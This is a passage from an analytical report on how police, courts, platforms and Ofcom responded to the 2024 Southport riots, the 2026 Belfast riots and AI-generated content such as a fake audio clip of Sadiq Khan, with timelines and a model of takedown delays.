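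In their second report, in May 2025, the inspectors said the police had not kept pace with online communications. They found no conclusive evidence that any group had planned the disorder, and mostly blamed disaffected individuals, influencers and groups that incited others (Jacques, 2025, *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*). Kennedy had seen calls to gather on far-right channels and on others, so far-right activists clearly took part. But the people involved were more loosely connected than the riot networks Brass described in Aligarh.

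The inspectors wanted forces to publish the facts online "repeatedly, continuously and effectively" so that others would not take over the narrative. Tobitt (2025), in *Police told to do better to fill information void*, reported this advice and Cooke's call for the police to be more open with journalists. Cooke wanted forces to tell people either what was happening or that a claim was plainly untrue. Merseyside Police could have done the latter on the evening of 29 July.

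The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) objected that law enforcement "cannot and should not regulate social media" and that the inspectors had placed unrealistic expectations on forces. It also rejected Cooke's complaint that, nine months on, the police had held no national debrief, saying they had held several on intelligence and crime. The NPCC was right that police have no power to take down a post. The inspectors had recognised this too, and argued that it made the police's own public communication more important. The two sides disagreed mainly about who should pay for the staff.

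Even with better monitoring, Kennedy might not have known where to send her officers. On 30 July her force saw calls to gather at ten locations on three dates, and it could not access some of the channels. It planned for a vigil, which about 1,000 people attended. About 70 others stood apart from the mourners and gathered outside the town hall after the vigil. At 19:40 they advanced on the mosque, which had people inside. Officers in ordinary dress realised where the group was heading and formed a line round the building, and the violence began within seven minutes. Officers on standby and reinforcements from across the north-west then joined them.

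The response to the mosque attack was quick and probably saved lives, but the first officers lacked the numbers and equipment to stop a riot. The Metropolitan Police had both for a protest in London. They learned at 7 p.m. on 30 July that it was planned for Whitehall, where many government offices are. By the next evening they had gathered 22 public order units, about 550 officers, for a crowd of 500 to 1,000. Protesters threw things and tried to break through to Parliament Square, but the police held them back and made 111 arrests.

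Police in Hull had more warning than police in London, but the outcome was worse. Humberside's chief constable said in evidence published by UK Parliament that the force learned on the Tuesday of a protest planned for Saturday 3 August. The organiser told the police that a public post had drawn more interest than usual. The force would normally have sent 10 to 15 officers. It set up a full public order command instead, but the protest still turned violent. After the first riot, police everywhere had days of notice, but trained officers were scarce because several towns needed them at once.

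MPs accepted that forces had in several cases been unprepared for the violence, which put officers at "significant risk", according to BBC News' *MPs reject two-tier policing claims in 2024 riots*. They rejected the claim of "two-tier policing", that police treated right-wing protesters more harshly than others, and called the police response entirely appropriate given the criminality.

### How long the platforms took

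Platforms could act against calls for violence without waiting for the police, and they did not need the attacker's name to remove a post about burning down a hotel. In their accounts of what they did, they seldom report when they acted.

| Company | What it said it did | When |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Took the false name out of suggested searches, then out of search results | The same evening, then the next day |
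| Google | Began to monitor YouTube | 29 July |
| Google | Removed three channels | By 13 August |
| Meta | Labelled posts with the false name and showed them to fewer people | "Within hours" of their appearing |
| Meta | Removed 24,000 posts for violence and incitement | No times given |
| X | Acted on "tens of thousands" of items | No times given |

TikTok told MPs that it would have liked to respond faster. X pointed to Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and that appear under a post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked at 1,060 posts from five large accounts that had spread false or hateful claims during the riots, and found a note on only one. Not all of those posts needed a correction, but one note is still very few for accounts that drew more than 430 million views.

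Ofcom had little power at the time because most of the duties in the Online Safety Act were not yet in force. Its chief executive, Dawes (2024), reported to the government on 22 October, 85 days after the attack. She wrote that most services had acted rapidly but that the responses were "uneven". On some platforms the false identity kept spreading for the three days before the real one became public, even where there was evidence of intent to stir up hatred. People named targets for arson in closed groups with thousands of members. Dawes did not say which companies had done badly, because they had given Ofcom the information in confidence.

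MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were harsher, calling the companies' responses "inconsistent and inadequate". They also concluded that the Act would have made little difference even if fully in force, because it does not cover most false but legal statements. The minister responsible, Baroness Jones, disagreed, saying Ofcom could have insisted that platforms remove illegal posts. Both views are plausible because they concern different material. Under the Act, a post calling for arson is illegal, but in most cases a post claiming that the killer came by boat is not. The police inspectors doubted that platforms would remove even the illegal posts in time to matter. Ofcom started work on crisis rules the day after Dawes's letter, according to a request quoted in Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), and published them in June 2026.

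The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) provides the best evidence of how one company handled individual posts. It covers three Facebook posts. The first, from 31 July, called for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived. The second, from 4 August, showed a giant white man chasing Muslim men and gave a time and place to gather in Newcastle. The third showed Muslim men with a knife pursuing a toddler. The images in the last two posts were probably AI-generated.

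Users reported all three posts. Meta's automated review found no violations, and the users' appeals were also rejected automatically. Nobody at the company looked at the posts until the Oversight Board chose the cases, on 3 December according to Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024). Meta then removed the first post, about four months after it appeared, but defended the other two, saying that the picture of the giant contained no threat or target. The Board replied that this "strains credibility" and ordered Meta to remove both. It applied the six factors of the Rabat Plan and found that all three posts could lead to imminent violence because people shared them during the riots.

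None of the three posts was important in itself, and the most popular had just over 1,000 views. They are useful because the ordinary system handled them badly at every step.

The Board's second complaint was about the crisis protocol, which Meta activated on 5 August, a week after the attack, according to a footnote to the MPs' report. On 6 August Meta declared Britain a temporary high-risk location, which allowed it to remove any call to bring weapons to a place or to force entry to one. The designation lasted until 20 August, but it covered about the last two days of the nine-day riots, which ended on 7 August. Meta answered that it had "immediately" set up a dedicated team after the attack, according to News Sniffer's *Meta 'hastily' changed moderation policy with little regard to impact*. The Board agreed that a working group had existed, but noted that Meta had not opened an operations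 centre to bring specialists together and respond in real time.

Starting the protocol earlier would have helped with some posts, but the one about smashing mosques broke Meta's everyday rules and needed only human review. The Board recommended that Meta define conditions that would start the protocol automatically, because the existing list of conditions "may or may not" lead to activation. It also recommended that in-house staff see posts that could lead to imminent violence and give quick guidance to the reviewers who handle most reports.

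### Sentences within days

An English judge imprisoned a man for using Facebook to urge people to attack a hotel in Leeds long before any human reviewer at Meta read the post about smashing mosques.

| Defendant | Accusation | Date of the act | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derek Drummond | Violent disorder and assaulting an officer in Southport | 30 July 2024 | 3 years, 7 August | 8 days |
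| Jordan Parlour | Facebook posts about the Leeds hotel | 3–4 August | 20 months, 9 August | 5 to 6 days |
| Tyler Kay | Posts on X calling for arson at hotels | 7 August | 38 months, 9 August | 2 days |
| Lucy Connolly | A post on X calling for the same | 29 July | 31 months, 17 October | 80 days |
| Ricky Jones | Encouraging violent disorder in a speech | 7 August | Acquitted, 15 August 2025 | A year |

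The cases moved quickly mostly because the first four defendants pleaded guilty. A guilty plea removes the need for a trial, and in England an early one cuts the sentence by up to a third. The evidence was also unusually good, because rioters appeared in footage from the police and their own phones, and people who posted online had left a written record. There was footage in Karbi Anglong too, but the accused contested the case.

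The government made these cases a priority and found extra prison places, although the prisons were almost full. In July, before the riots, it had announced that from September it would release many prisoners after they had served 40% of their sentences. On 19 August it began to hold some defendants in police cells in the north of England until prisons had room for them. By May 2025 the police had made 1,840 arrests and charged 1,103 people, according to Jacques, and courts had jailed hundreds.

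Cooke said that the swift sentences "undoubtedly had a deterrent effect". They could not have deterred anyone in Southport, since the first came eight days after the riot there, but they may have helped to end the disorder. On the evening of 7 August, after the first sentences, almost none of the attacks expected on immigration lawyers' offices in dozens of towns took place. But thousands of police officers and thousands of anti-racist demonstrators were also on the streets that evening, so the effect of the sentences is no easier to isolate than that of the shutdowns in Mandalay and Kandy.

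Critics thought that some defendants had pleaded guilty under pressure. A defendant refused bail may wait months in prison for a trial, so even someone with a defence may see a guilty plea as the quicker way out. The acquittals give this objection some weight. A jury cleared Jones, a Labour councillor who had told a crowd that people should cut the throats of fascists. A jury in Wales cleared a former Royal Marine of stirring up racial hatred in a video he had posted after the Southport attack. Neither case proves that anyone who pleaded guilty was innocent, and juries sometimes acquit for reasons of their own, but the acquittals suggest that the fast route did little to test cases that depended on what words meant.

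The argument over the severity of sentences centred on Connolly, a childminder married to a Conservative councillor. At 8.30 p.m. on the day of the attack, before any riot, she posted a message telling people to set fire to hotels "for all I care". She deleted it within hours, but received a longer sentence than some people who had taken part in violence. Supporters made her a symbol of free speech and of "two-tier" justice, particularly after Jones's acquittal. But about 310,000 people saw the post while others were deciding what to do, and she had admitted intending to stir up racial hatred. The Court of Appeal refused to reduce her sentence in May 2025.

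### Disclosing ethnicity

Merseyside Police faced a similar decision ten months later. On 26 May 2025 a man drove a car into crowds at Liverpool Football Club's victory parade and injured more than 100 people. Speculation about a terrorist attack began at once. About two hours later the force announced that it had arrested a 53-year-old white British man from the Liverpool area. After the Southport attack the force had taken a day to say that a name was wrong, and had never announced the suspect's religion.

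No riot followed. Professional Security, a trade publication, took Southport and Liverpool as evidence that "saying nothing is never a neutral decision". But Liverpool is weak evidence that early disclosure prevents riots. The driver belonged to the majority, so the truth gave nobody a reason to attack a minority, and nobody knows what would have happened if the police had said less. Liverpool does show that a force can release such details within hours of an arrest without wrecking the case, since the driver, Paul Doyle, pleaded guilty that November.

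On 13 August 2025 the NPCC and the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, issued interim guidance for England and Wales. It encouraged forces to consider disclosing the nationality and ethnicity of people charged in high-profile cases, for example where false claims are raising tension. Each force still decided for itself. The guidance followed another dispute, in which politicians accused Warwickshire Police of hiding the background of two men charged over the alleged rape of a child.

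The guidance would have come too late for Southport because it applied only from charge. The police charged Rudakubana about 60 hours after the attack and 28 hours after the violence at the mosque. To act within the window, a force has to speak at the time of arrest, as Merseyside did in Liverpool, when it knows less and may get a detail wrong. Kennedy had taken several hours to change "originally from Cardiff" to "born in Cardiff".

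Race equality campaigners objected to the police disclosing suspects' backgrounds at all. If the police announce that a suspect is white in order to protect Muslims, they imply that the crime would have reflected on Muslims if he had been one. The mosque in Southport would have been just as innocent if the attacker had prayed there. Regular disclosure would also lead the public to expect the police to say quickly when a suspect is white British, and people would take any delay as a sign that the suspect is foreign. A force could then no longer avoid feeding a rumour by saying nothing.

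Supporters of publishing ethnicity can reply that the rumour had already made ethnicity the subject, and that people inside a besieged mosque need the false claim corrected more than they need the police to uphold a principle. This is a good argument for correcting a specific lie, but a much weaker one for publishing ethnicity routinely, because a routine policy would also cover cases in which the rumour is true. Una Hakika's staff could briefly delay confirming such a rumour, but this would be harder for a British force that has promised openness.

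## Crisis rules, takedown deadlines and the Belfast riots, 2025 to 2026

Ofcom published its measures for online crises on 9 June 2026, twenty-two months after the Southport attack. That evening, masked men in Belfast blocked roads, burned cars and threw petrol bombs at the homes of immigrants. The measures had no legal force yet and set no deadline in hours. Four months earlier, India had given platforms three hours to obey a takedown order. Belfast is a good case for comparing the two approaches because the police published a timestamped log of their statements and the video that roused the crowd was genuine.

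### What Ofcom asks of platforms

Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an exceptional event that seriously endangers the public in the United Kingdom. It must also be very probable that a significant increase in illegal content on the platform in question has helped to cause the threat, or that the threat has caused or will cause such an increase. The definition therefore covers a wave of illegal posts that starts a riot, as well as a real attack that sets off a wave of illegal posts.

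The content has to fall under terrorism, hate, harassment and threats, or foreign interference. Parallel measures protect children from abuse, hate and violent content, some of which is lawful for adults. A crisis can be local, and an event abroad can cause one if it endangers people in Britain.

Each platform decides for itself whether it is in a crisis, and neither Ofcom nor the government can declare one. The closest the government can come to doing so is to use section 175 of the Online Safety Act, which lets a minister direct Ofcom to make platforms state publicly what they are doing about a threat. A platform should take a notice from Ofcom under this section into account, but may still conclude that there is no crisis on its service.

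Platforms within scope should write a crisis protocol in advance. It lists the indicators they will watch, such as news reports, warnings from police or trusted flaggers, and a jump in user complaints. It also describes what the response team will do and who will be on it, which must include people senior enough to make decisions. Ofcom's examples of the team's work are moving reviewers onto the crisis, giving them new guidance, searching for keywords, and having people check trending content. The measures apply to large platforms with at least a medium risk of the listed harms and to smaller ones with a high risk. Ofcom refused to exempt small platforms because illegal material often appears on them before it reaches large ones.

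Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026), a large platform should also give the police a dedicated channel if it "determines that a crisis is occurring or is likely to occur". Read literally, this means the channel opens only after the platform has recognised the crisis, so the police cannot use it to raise the alarm. Ofcom counts information from police as a possible indicator of a crisis, but that information would have to arrive some other way. Ofcom estimates that setting up a channel takes one or two days of staff time, and in Belfast the first violence came within a day of the attack. A sensible platform would set up the channel beforehand, but the draft does not call for this.

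The platform should review its response and record the key decisions when the crisis ends or after 90 days, whichever comes first. Ofcom regards a crisis as a short event, and expects a platform that still faces the problem after 90 days to have changed its normal operations. That timescale suits a riot, but in a war as long as Ethiopia's, much depends on how good the normal operations are.

The platform doesn't have to publish the review or send it to Ofcom, though Ofcom can demand it. Ofcom suggests logging the timing of each decision but doesn't require it. When charities and public bodies asked for more openness, Ofcom answered that the reviews might contain commercial secrets and that collecting all of them would burden everyone. The public will therefore still depend on the platforms to learn how long they took to respond.

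### A deadline without hours

Once a platform has decided that a crisis is happening or likely, it should deploy its team "as soon as reasonably practicable". Demos, a British think tank, had asked for a limit of eight hours, citing research that found harmful posts peak in the first hours of a crisis. Ofcom accepted the research and clarified the wording in response, but rejected the limit because it saw too little evidence that one standard would suit every platform.

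In a crisis, a platform takes time to recognise what is happening, to put a team to work and to act on particular posts. Ofcom's phrase covers only the second of these. In 2024 Meta lost most of its time on recognition, since it started its protocol a week after the Southport attack. Under the new measures it would at least have had to watch its indicators regularly, and by the second day news reports alone should have been enough to recognise the crisis. Ofcom could then have asked why Meta waited. But the measures don't set a maximum delay, so Ofcom would have to argue case by case that a platform had waited too long.

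Judging by the cost estimates, the measures would change little. For a large platform, Ofcom's highest figures for the protocol, the police channel, team training and one review total £47,000. Ofcom assumes a core team of five to ten people and expects platforms to redeploy existing reviewers. Full Fact objected that one large platform had used more than 100 staff during the 2024 riots. In Myanmar and Ethiopia, a shortage of people who could read the posts caused the slowest responses, and Ofcom's estimate includes no new hires. Ofcom's existing codes do separately recommend that platforms employ enough moderators.

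The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes* describes Ofcom's emergency measures as recommendations. Savage (2026), in *UK regulator orders social media firms to adopt measures*, therefore went too far in reporting for the Guardian that Ofcom had "ordered" companies to have them in place. A platform that follows the measures counts as meeting its duties under the Act, but it can use another method if it can show that the method works as well. Ignoring a code is not an offence in itself, although courts and Ofcom must take the code into account.

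### The regulator's own clock

Ofcom's reply to the freedom of information request gives most of the dates for its own work.

| Date | Step | Time since the Southport attack |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | Ofcom starts work on the measures | 86 days |
| 30 June 2025 | Ofcom opens a consultation | 11 months |
| 21–26 May 2026 | Ofcom gives final internal approval | Nearly 22 months |
| 9 June 2026 | Ofcom publishes its decision | Over 22 months |
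| 18 June 2026 | The government puts the measures before Parliament | Nearly 23 months |
| Early autumn 2026 | Ofcom expects the measures to take effect | About 26 months |

The last date comes from an implementation plan by Ofcom (2023), as updated on 28 July 2026. This was the fast route, because Ofcom had separated the crisis measures from a larger package and decided on them months before the rest. By law, Ofcom must consult, either House of Parliament then has 40 days to reject the text, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them. The two waiting periods alone total 61 days, and the summer recess made the wait longer.

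Slow rule-making does less harm than a slow response to a riot, because one rule covers every later crisis. But riots broke out in Northern Ireland in two more summers before this rule could apply, in Ballymena in June 2025 and in Belfast a year later. The Act's ordinary duties on illegal content had been in force since March 2025, so platforms could not lawfully ignore threats in the meantime.

### Deadlines in hours

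Anyone with the times can check whether a platform met a deadline set in hours. India has some of the shortest such deadlines. Its IT Rules set the conditions under which a platform escapes liability for what its users post, and the government amended them on 10 February 2026. Since 20 February, platforms have had three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful material after a court order or a written order from a senior official. A police officer who issues such an order must be at least a deputy inspector general. Platforms have two hours, down from 24, to act on complaints of intimate images or impersonation, including morphed images.

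The three-hour deadline starts only when the platform receives an order. WhatsApp had received no order about the kidnapping clips that circulated around Rainpada for months, and it could not have removed them from encrypted chats anyway. The rule also depends on officials wanting to act. If Wilkinson is right, a state government that doesn't need minority votes may not sign an order against the people inciting a riot, though it can still sign orders against its critics. A platform has little time in three hours to check whether an order is lawful, and it may lose its legal protection if it refuses a valid one, so removing the post will usually be safer.

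The European Union requires platforms to remove content within one hour only if it is terrorist content and a national authority has issued a removal order. For other crises, the EU relies on two articles of the Digital Services Act, neither of which sets a deadline in hours. If the board of national regulators recommends it, the European Commission can use Article 36 to require very large platforms to assess whether they are contributing to a crisis, take measures against it and report back. The requirement lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it once by up to three more. Article 48 provides for voluntary crisis protocols that platforms, authorities and others draw up in advance.

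Ofcom considered Article 36 when it wrote its own definition of a crisis, but the two differ. In the EU a public authority decides that a crisis exists, whereas in Britain the platform does. The EU's definition includes threats to public health, but any threat must affect the Union or a significant part of it, so a riot in one city would probably not qualify. The EU authority also needs a recommendation from a board first, so it could hardly act within a day. Article 36 therefore looks better suited to a war or a pandemic than to a riot.

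In October 2026, Ofcom (2026) announced that X had submitted the first of its quarterly reports on how it responds when users flag suspected hate and terror content. Unlike the reviews under the crisis measures, these reports don't require a special demand from Ofcom. But they cover only the time after a user complains.

The effect of a takedown deadline depends on how long a post keeps spreading. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Moderating Harmful Online Content*, modelled posts the way seismologists model aftershocks. Each post sets off others, mostly soon afterwards, and each of those can set off more. They examined a 24-hour limit taken from European rules and concluded that it can still reduce the harm from the most harmful posts, even on a platform as fast as Twitter.

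This seems odd, because half of the response to a typical tweet comes within about 24 minutes. A simple version of the model explains it. Let h be the half-life of a single post, and let n, which is below 1, be the average number of further posts it directly sets off. As old posts fade, new ones partly replace them, so total activity halves every h / (1 − n). If a platform removes the whole chain after a delay of L, it prevents a share 2^(−L(1 − n)/h) of the follow-on posts. The results below use h = 24 minutes.

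| n | Follow-on posts expected in total | Prevented after 3 hours | After 8 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 0.9 | 9 | 59% | 25% | 2% |
| 0.98 | 49 | 90% | 76% | 44% |

A 24-hour limit does almost nothing against an ordinary post, but such a post reaches few people. In the most contagious chains, the limit still prevents almost half of the follow-on posts. A three-hour limit makes the biggest difference in the middle row, where it raises the share prevented from 2% to 59%. Trusted flaggers with little time should therefore start with the posts most likely to keep spreading.

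The table assumes that the platform removes every copy and that the deadline runs from the first post. If an official takes a day to notice the chain and write an order, a three-hour rule means removal after 27 hours, and the share of posts prevented in the most contagious chain falls from 90% to 39%. With that extra day, India's cut in the deadline from 36 hours to three shortens the total delay by a little more than half, from 60 hours to 27. The figures also cover only posts, and a few hundred of the people who see them may be enough for a riot.

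### Belfast, June 2026

Late on Monday 8 June 2026, a man with a knife attacked Stephen Ogilvie, who was in his forties, on Kinnaird Avenue in north Belfast. Bystanders, one with a hurling stick, fought the attacker off. Ogilvie survived but lost an eye. Police arrived within minutes and arrested a man in his thirties. A video of the attack went viral.

The following sequence combines the times of the Police Service of Northern Ireland's published statements (PSNI, 2026) with two times from The Irish Times' *A visual timeline of how foreign agitators helped spark racist riots*.

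| Date and time | Event | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June, about 22:30 | Knife attack and arrest | |
| 9 June, 00:16 | Police announce the stabbing and the arrest | Under 2 hours |
| 09:50 | Police say the suspect is believed to be Somali | 11 hours |
| 12:36 | Police say he is Sudanese | 14 hours |
| 15:00 | Police say they know of calls to protest that evening | 16 to 17 hours |
| 18:45 | Police announce a charge of attempted murder | 20 hours |
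| 19:00 | Masked demonstrators start to block streets | 20 to 21 hours |
| 20:40 | Police report vehicles on fire | 22 hours |
| Before 23:00 | Men petrol-bomb houses in north Belfast | About 24 hours |
| 10 June, 12:55 | Police announce the first riot charge | 38 hours |
| 17:20 | Police warn of false images of the victim | 43 hours |
| 18:30 | Police warn against posting people's addresses | 44 hours |

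The escalation window was 20 to 22 hours, about ten hours shorter than in Southport. The violence left 27 people homeless, the youngest a two-month-old baby. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Racist riots in Belfast recall the darkest days of the Troubles* (2026) reports that the fire brigade attended 62 incidents, and quotes a local councillor's estimate that 50 to 100 families had moved out overnight. A 23-year-old man told The Irish Times that he had grown up in Belfast, but that a mob had threatened him as a foreigner when he went to check on his house.

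The police were more open than Merseyside Police had been in 2024. They gave the suspect's nationality 11 hours after the attack and before any charge, although the national guidance for England and Wales encouraged this only once a suspect had been charged. They corrected an error in their first version in under three hours. They also said that posts about the victim's condition were inaccurate and that nothing so far suggested terrorism.

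None of this prevented the riot, and it is hard to see how it could have. In Southport, police could correct the false claim that the attacker had come by boat. In Belfast, the suspect was a Sudanese refugee and the video did show the attack, so police had no central lie to correct. Saying nothing would probably have been worse, since people would have guessed. A force that promises openness will sometimes have to publish facts that a mob can use, and openness alone will not protect people from violence.

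The victim's family may have had more influence. At 10.30 pm on 10 June, two days after the attack, they said that he was stable, that they did not support the violence, and that Northern Ireland depended on its migrants. They asked people not to use the attack to cause division, and added, "do not do this in the name of our loved one". There was little disorder the next night. By then the police had also made arrests and asked other forces for help, so the effect of the statement is unclear, but rioters who said they were avenging Ogilvie could not easily dismiss his family. It would be wrong to expect a family at a hospital bedside to make such a statement sooner.

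### Which delays a rule could have shortened

A WhatsApp message listed 26 places in and around Belfast and told men over 18 to wear dark clothing and "be prepared to fight or be arrested". A reviewer could have judged it in seconds, but WhatsApp could not read it. Ofcom acknowledged that lawbreakers may move to encrypted services but recommended no particular technology in response. WhatsApp's forwarding limits already applied to the message but did not stop it from reaching enough men.

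On open platforms a quick response could have done more. If Ofcom's measures had been in force, the police statement at 09:50 on 9 June, which declared a critical incident and mentioned the footage, would have been a strong indicator of a crisis. A team that started then would have had about nine hours before the streets filled. Demos's eight-hour limit, counted from the attack, would have expired at 06:30, more than twelve hours before the streets filled. Removing open calls for violence in that time would probably have cut the turnout, but it is doubtful that it would have prevented the riot, because men who had the WhatsApp message did not need the open posts.

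The Irish Times reports that high-profile figures, including the far-right activist Tommy Robinson and X's owner, Elon Musk, shared lists of places where protests could happen. Musk also reposted a message that said "millions must go" above a still from the attack video. Naming the place of a protest is normally lawful, so a crisis team might have left the lists alone. But under Ofcom's measures X would decide for itself whether it was in a crisis, which is an obvious weakness when its owner is among those reported to have shared the lists. If a platform failed to identify a crisis, Ofcom's best response would be to demand its records afterwards.

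Ofcom moved faster than in 2024, when it took a week to make its first statement. It wrote an open letter to platforms on 10 June, the day after the first riot. According to a member of the public who requested Ofcom's records, Ofcom used the letter to remind platforms of their duties and to say that its role was not to tell them to take down specific posts. Ofcom replied that it held no record of deciding to send a letter instead of taking formal action, because the letter did not rule out other steps.

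The longest delay in Belfast was in responding to a list of addresses. The Irish Times reports that a "hit list" had circulated online among far-right groups since August 2025 and that the police received it in January 2026. Platforms therefore had about ten months before the riot to find the list, and the police had about five to respond to it. A crisis protocol would not have helped, because there was no crisis in January. A three-hour takedown rule would have helped only if an official had issued an order. Platforms already had a duty to deal with illegal threats, and the police could have warned the households or patrolled their streets.

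Nobody has shown that the rioters used the list, but publishing the home addresses of people a mob might attack is clearly dangerous, as it was in Mandalay in 2014. At 18:30 on 10 June, the day after the first houses burned, the police publicly warned about posting addresses. Distressed families had been calling them.

Police numbers were another constraint. At 15:00 on 9 June the force knew that protests were coming and promised more officers on the streets. The next day, after disorder in about a dozen places, the chief constable announced that he had asked forces elsewhere for reinforcements. A volunteer who took food to frightened families told the Bureau that police had taken 20 minutes to reach a woman and two children whose house was on fire. Her account is second-hand, but a force dealing with many places at once could easily take that long. To get reinforcements in time, the chief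 constable would probably have had to ask for them within hours of the attack, before he knew whether there would be a riot.

People in Belfast disagree about how far the internet was responsible for the riots. The police said there was "significant co-ordination" through social media, some of it from outside Ireland, and that there was no evidence at that stage that loyalist paramilitaries had organised the violence. Loyalists want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and their armed groups have a long history of driving people from their homes. The Bureau's reporter, Lara Whyte, argued that the riots needed at least the tacit support of those groups. Colm Walsh, a criminologist at Queen's University Belfast who studied the Ballymena riots, found much less sign of paramilitaries there than in earlier disorder. He blamed poor housing, frustration and distrust of public services.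 If Whyte is right, the men who took part had networks like those that Brass described in Aligarh, and could have gathered without X.

On the second day, Wednesday 10 June, anonymous posts ordered all businesses to close by 11 am. Shops, cafes and cinemas shut, about a dozen schools asked parents to collect their children, and public transport stopped at 5.30 pm. The worst violence that evening was at a hotel on the northern edge of the city that had housed asylum seekers. More than 200 people attacked the police there and injured 12 officers, but the police used a water cannon and kept the crowd out of the hotel. Nothing happened at most of the 26 places on the WhatsApp list.

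The warnings shut down the city, but there was no riot at most of the places they named. The shutdown and the police presence may have prevented some violence, and nobody could safely have ignored the list after Tuesday night. But the 26 names were little help to a police commander deciding where to send too few officers. Getting such a message to the police faster would not have made it more accurate.

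### Epsom and Southampton

Two English towns also had riots in 2026, which raise different problems. In the House of Commons on 1 July, an MP said that people had viewed false information more than two million times during the disorder in Epsom and Ewell, south of London. It was still trending on X two days after the police had clarified the facts, according to the record on Westminster Brief. The MP did not say how many of the views came after the correction. But X produces its own list of trending topics, and could have dropped the claim from it without deleting anyone's post. In the Southport case, TikTok had removed the false name from its suggested searches the same evening.

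In Epsom, the police had issued their correction, and the platform was responsible for the remaining delay. Ofcom's measures would not have shortened that delay unless the claim was illegal or formed part of a wider surge in illegal content. The MP wanted a single set of mandatory standards, but Kanishka Narayan, the minister for online safety, preferred to concentrate on the riskiest platforms.

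Savage reports that rioting broke out in Southampton over the police response to the fatal stabbing of Henry Nowak. Removing false posts faster would not settle a complaint about police conduct, and people who distrust the police have little reason to believe a police correction. An independent account might help, but it normally takes months.

### Whether the rules should cover falsehoods

Full Fact told Ofcom that the regulator's measures would miss much of what spread in 2024, because most misinformation is lawful. The charity wanted fact-checkers to get live data from platforms during a crisis, and argued that user-written notes could not replace fact-checkers. It also proposed a five-level scale so that platforms would start with mild steps before a situation became extreme.

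Ofcom replied that several levels would complicate and slow the decision to act. It also said that its codes can only help platforms meet their duties under the Act, which concern illegal content and content harmful to children. Antoniou (2026), in *Ofcom introduces crisis response measures under the Online Safety Act codes*, notes that the same limit kept public-health emergencies and environmental crises out of the measures. The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had investigated the Southport riots, raised the gap again in the Commons debate. Narayan told her that misinformation was "very much under consideration".

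Epsom supports Full Fact's case better than Belfast does. In Belfast the video was real, the suspect's origin was reported correctly, and the false images that the police denounced came after the first night. A duty to act on falsehoods would not have addressed the main cause of anger.

Other critics feared that the measures already went too far, and some wrongly believed that they gave the government emergency powers. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, found an error in Ofcom's consultation on online harm, which had repeated a false claim that a court convicted a woman of sending a false message. Police had in fact arrested her and released her without charge. Ofcom apologised. It had made the error despite having months to check the document, far longer than the minutes moderators have during a riot.

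Ofcom also accepts that a platform may write a protocol that puts speed before accuracy, and that this will remove lawful posts, including political speech and journalism. It considers a higher rate of such mistakes "likely to be proportionate" because crises are rare and the danger is serious. Meta made mistakes of this kind during the war in Gaza. The Belfast footage would pose the same problem. The police asked people not to share it, for the sake of the victim and the investigation, but it was also evidence of a widely discussed crime. Mass removal might have convinced many people that the authorities were hiding the attack.

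In October 2026 the Online Information Advisory Committee wrote that misinformation poses real threats but that there are "perhaps even greater threats from overreacting". It said that asking what Ofcom is doing about misinformation is much like asking what it is doing about people making mistakes on the internet. The committee also described how the gap in the law arose. The bill first gave Ofcom powers over some lawful but harmful content, and the committee was meant to advise on them. The powers came out of the bill in late 2022, but the committee stayed in.

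This is a strong argument against a general duty to remove falsehoods, but a weaker one against a narrow rule that platforms leave posts up and stop promoting a claim for a few days once the police have denied it. Such a rule would have dealt with the trending list in Epsom without requiring a judgment about anyone's intent. But the police can be wrong. Between 09:50 and 12:36 on 9 June, the official position in Belfast was that the suspect was believed to be Somali. If the police had gone on to deny other accounts, the rule would have stopped platforms from promoting the correct claim that he was Sudanese.

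## Generative AI and the time left to respond, 2023 to 2026

The video that angered people in Belfast was genuine, so the riot there did not need generative AI. AI can shorten the time between a trigger and the first violence only if it speeds up a step that was delaying the crowd. A crowd needs a story, some reason to believe it, and a time and place to meet. In most earlier cases, someone supplied all of these quickly with a phone or a keyboard. Since 2023, AI-generated material has circulated before or during several disturbances, and what it added to each needs examining.

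### A fake recording in London, November 2023

On 9 November 2023 an account called HJB News posted a fake recording of Sadiq Khan, London's first Muslim mayor, that sounded as if it had been made secretly. Someone had written the script and used AI to imitate his voice. It used an expletive to dismiss Remembrance weekend, when Britain honours its war dead, and said that a pro-Palestinian march that Saturday was more important. The BBC's *Khan says fake AI audio of him nearly led to serious disorder* reports that the clip went viral within hours, including among far-right groups, and that hateful comments about Khan surged.

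On Saturday 11 November counter-protesters, some of them connected to far-right groups, clashed with the police. Khan later said, "We almost had serious disorder." The recording may have made some people angrier, but nobody has shown that it brought anyone onto the street. Before it appeared, the prime minister had already called the march disrespectful, and the home secretary had wanted it cancelled.

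The police responded faster than in most of the earlier cases. Within two days, specialist officers had reviewed the clip and the force had announced that it was "artificial audio" and not a crime. According to the BBC's *Fake audio of Sadiq Khan is not a crime, says Met*, the Metropolitan Police were also deploying almost 2,000 officers in central London that weekend. They could plan for the march because its date was known in advance, and the plan did not depend on whether the recording was real. Khan said no social media company had contacted him or the authorities while the clip was spreading. TikTok said it removes such material, and X and Instagram did not answer the BBC.

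AI made a difference here by supplying apparent proof. People thought they were hearing the mayor say that he preferred one march to another, whereas a typed claim that he did would have been one more opinion. Jeremy Davis, whose X account had more than 58,000 followers, shared the recording and later apologised, calling it "a clever AI job", but he still suspected that Khan held such views.

### Pictures and songs in the 2024 riots

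Much of the AI material in the English riots of 2024 was not meant to fool anyone. *Riot Starter* (2026), by Stockwell, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), describes AI-generated songs that told people to "hunt down" groups they associated with the Southport attacker, and images of white men in Union Jack T-shirts chasing caricatured Muslims. The picture of a giant that the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove was also plainly not a real photograph, and it served as a poster with a time and place to gather in Newcastle.

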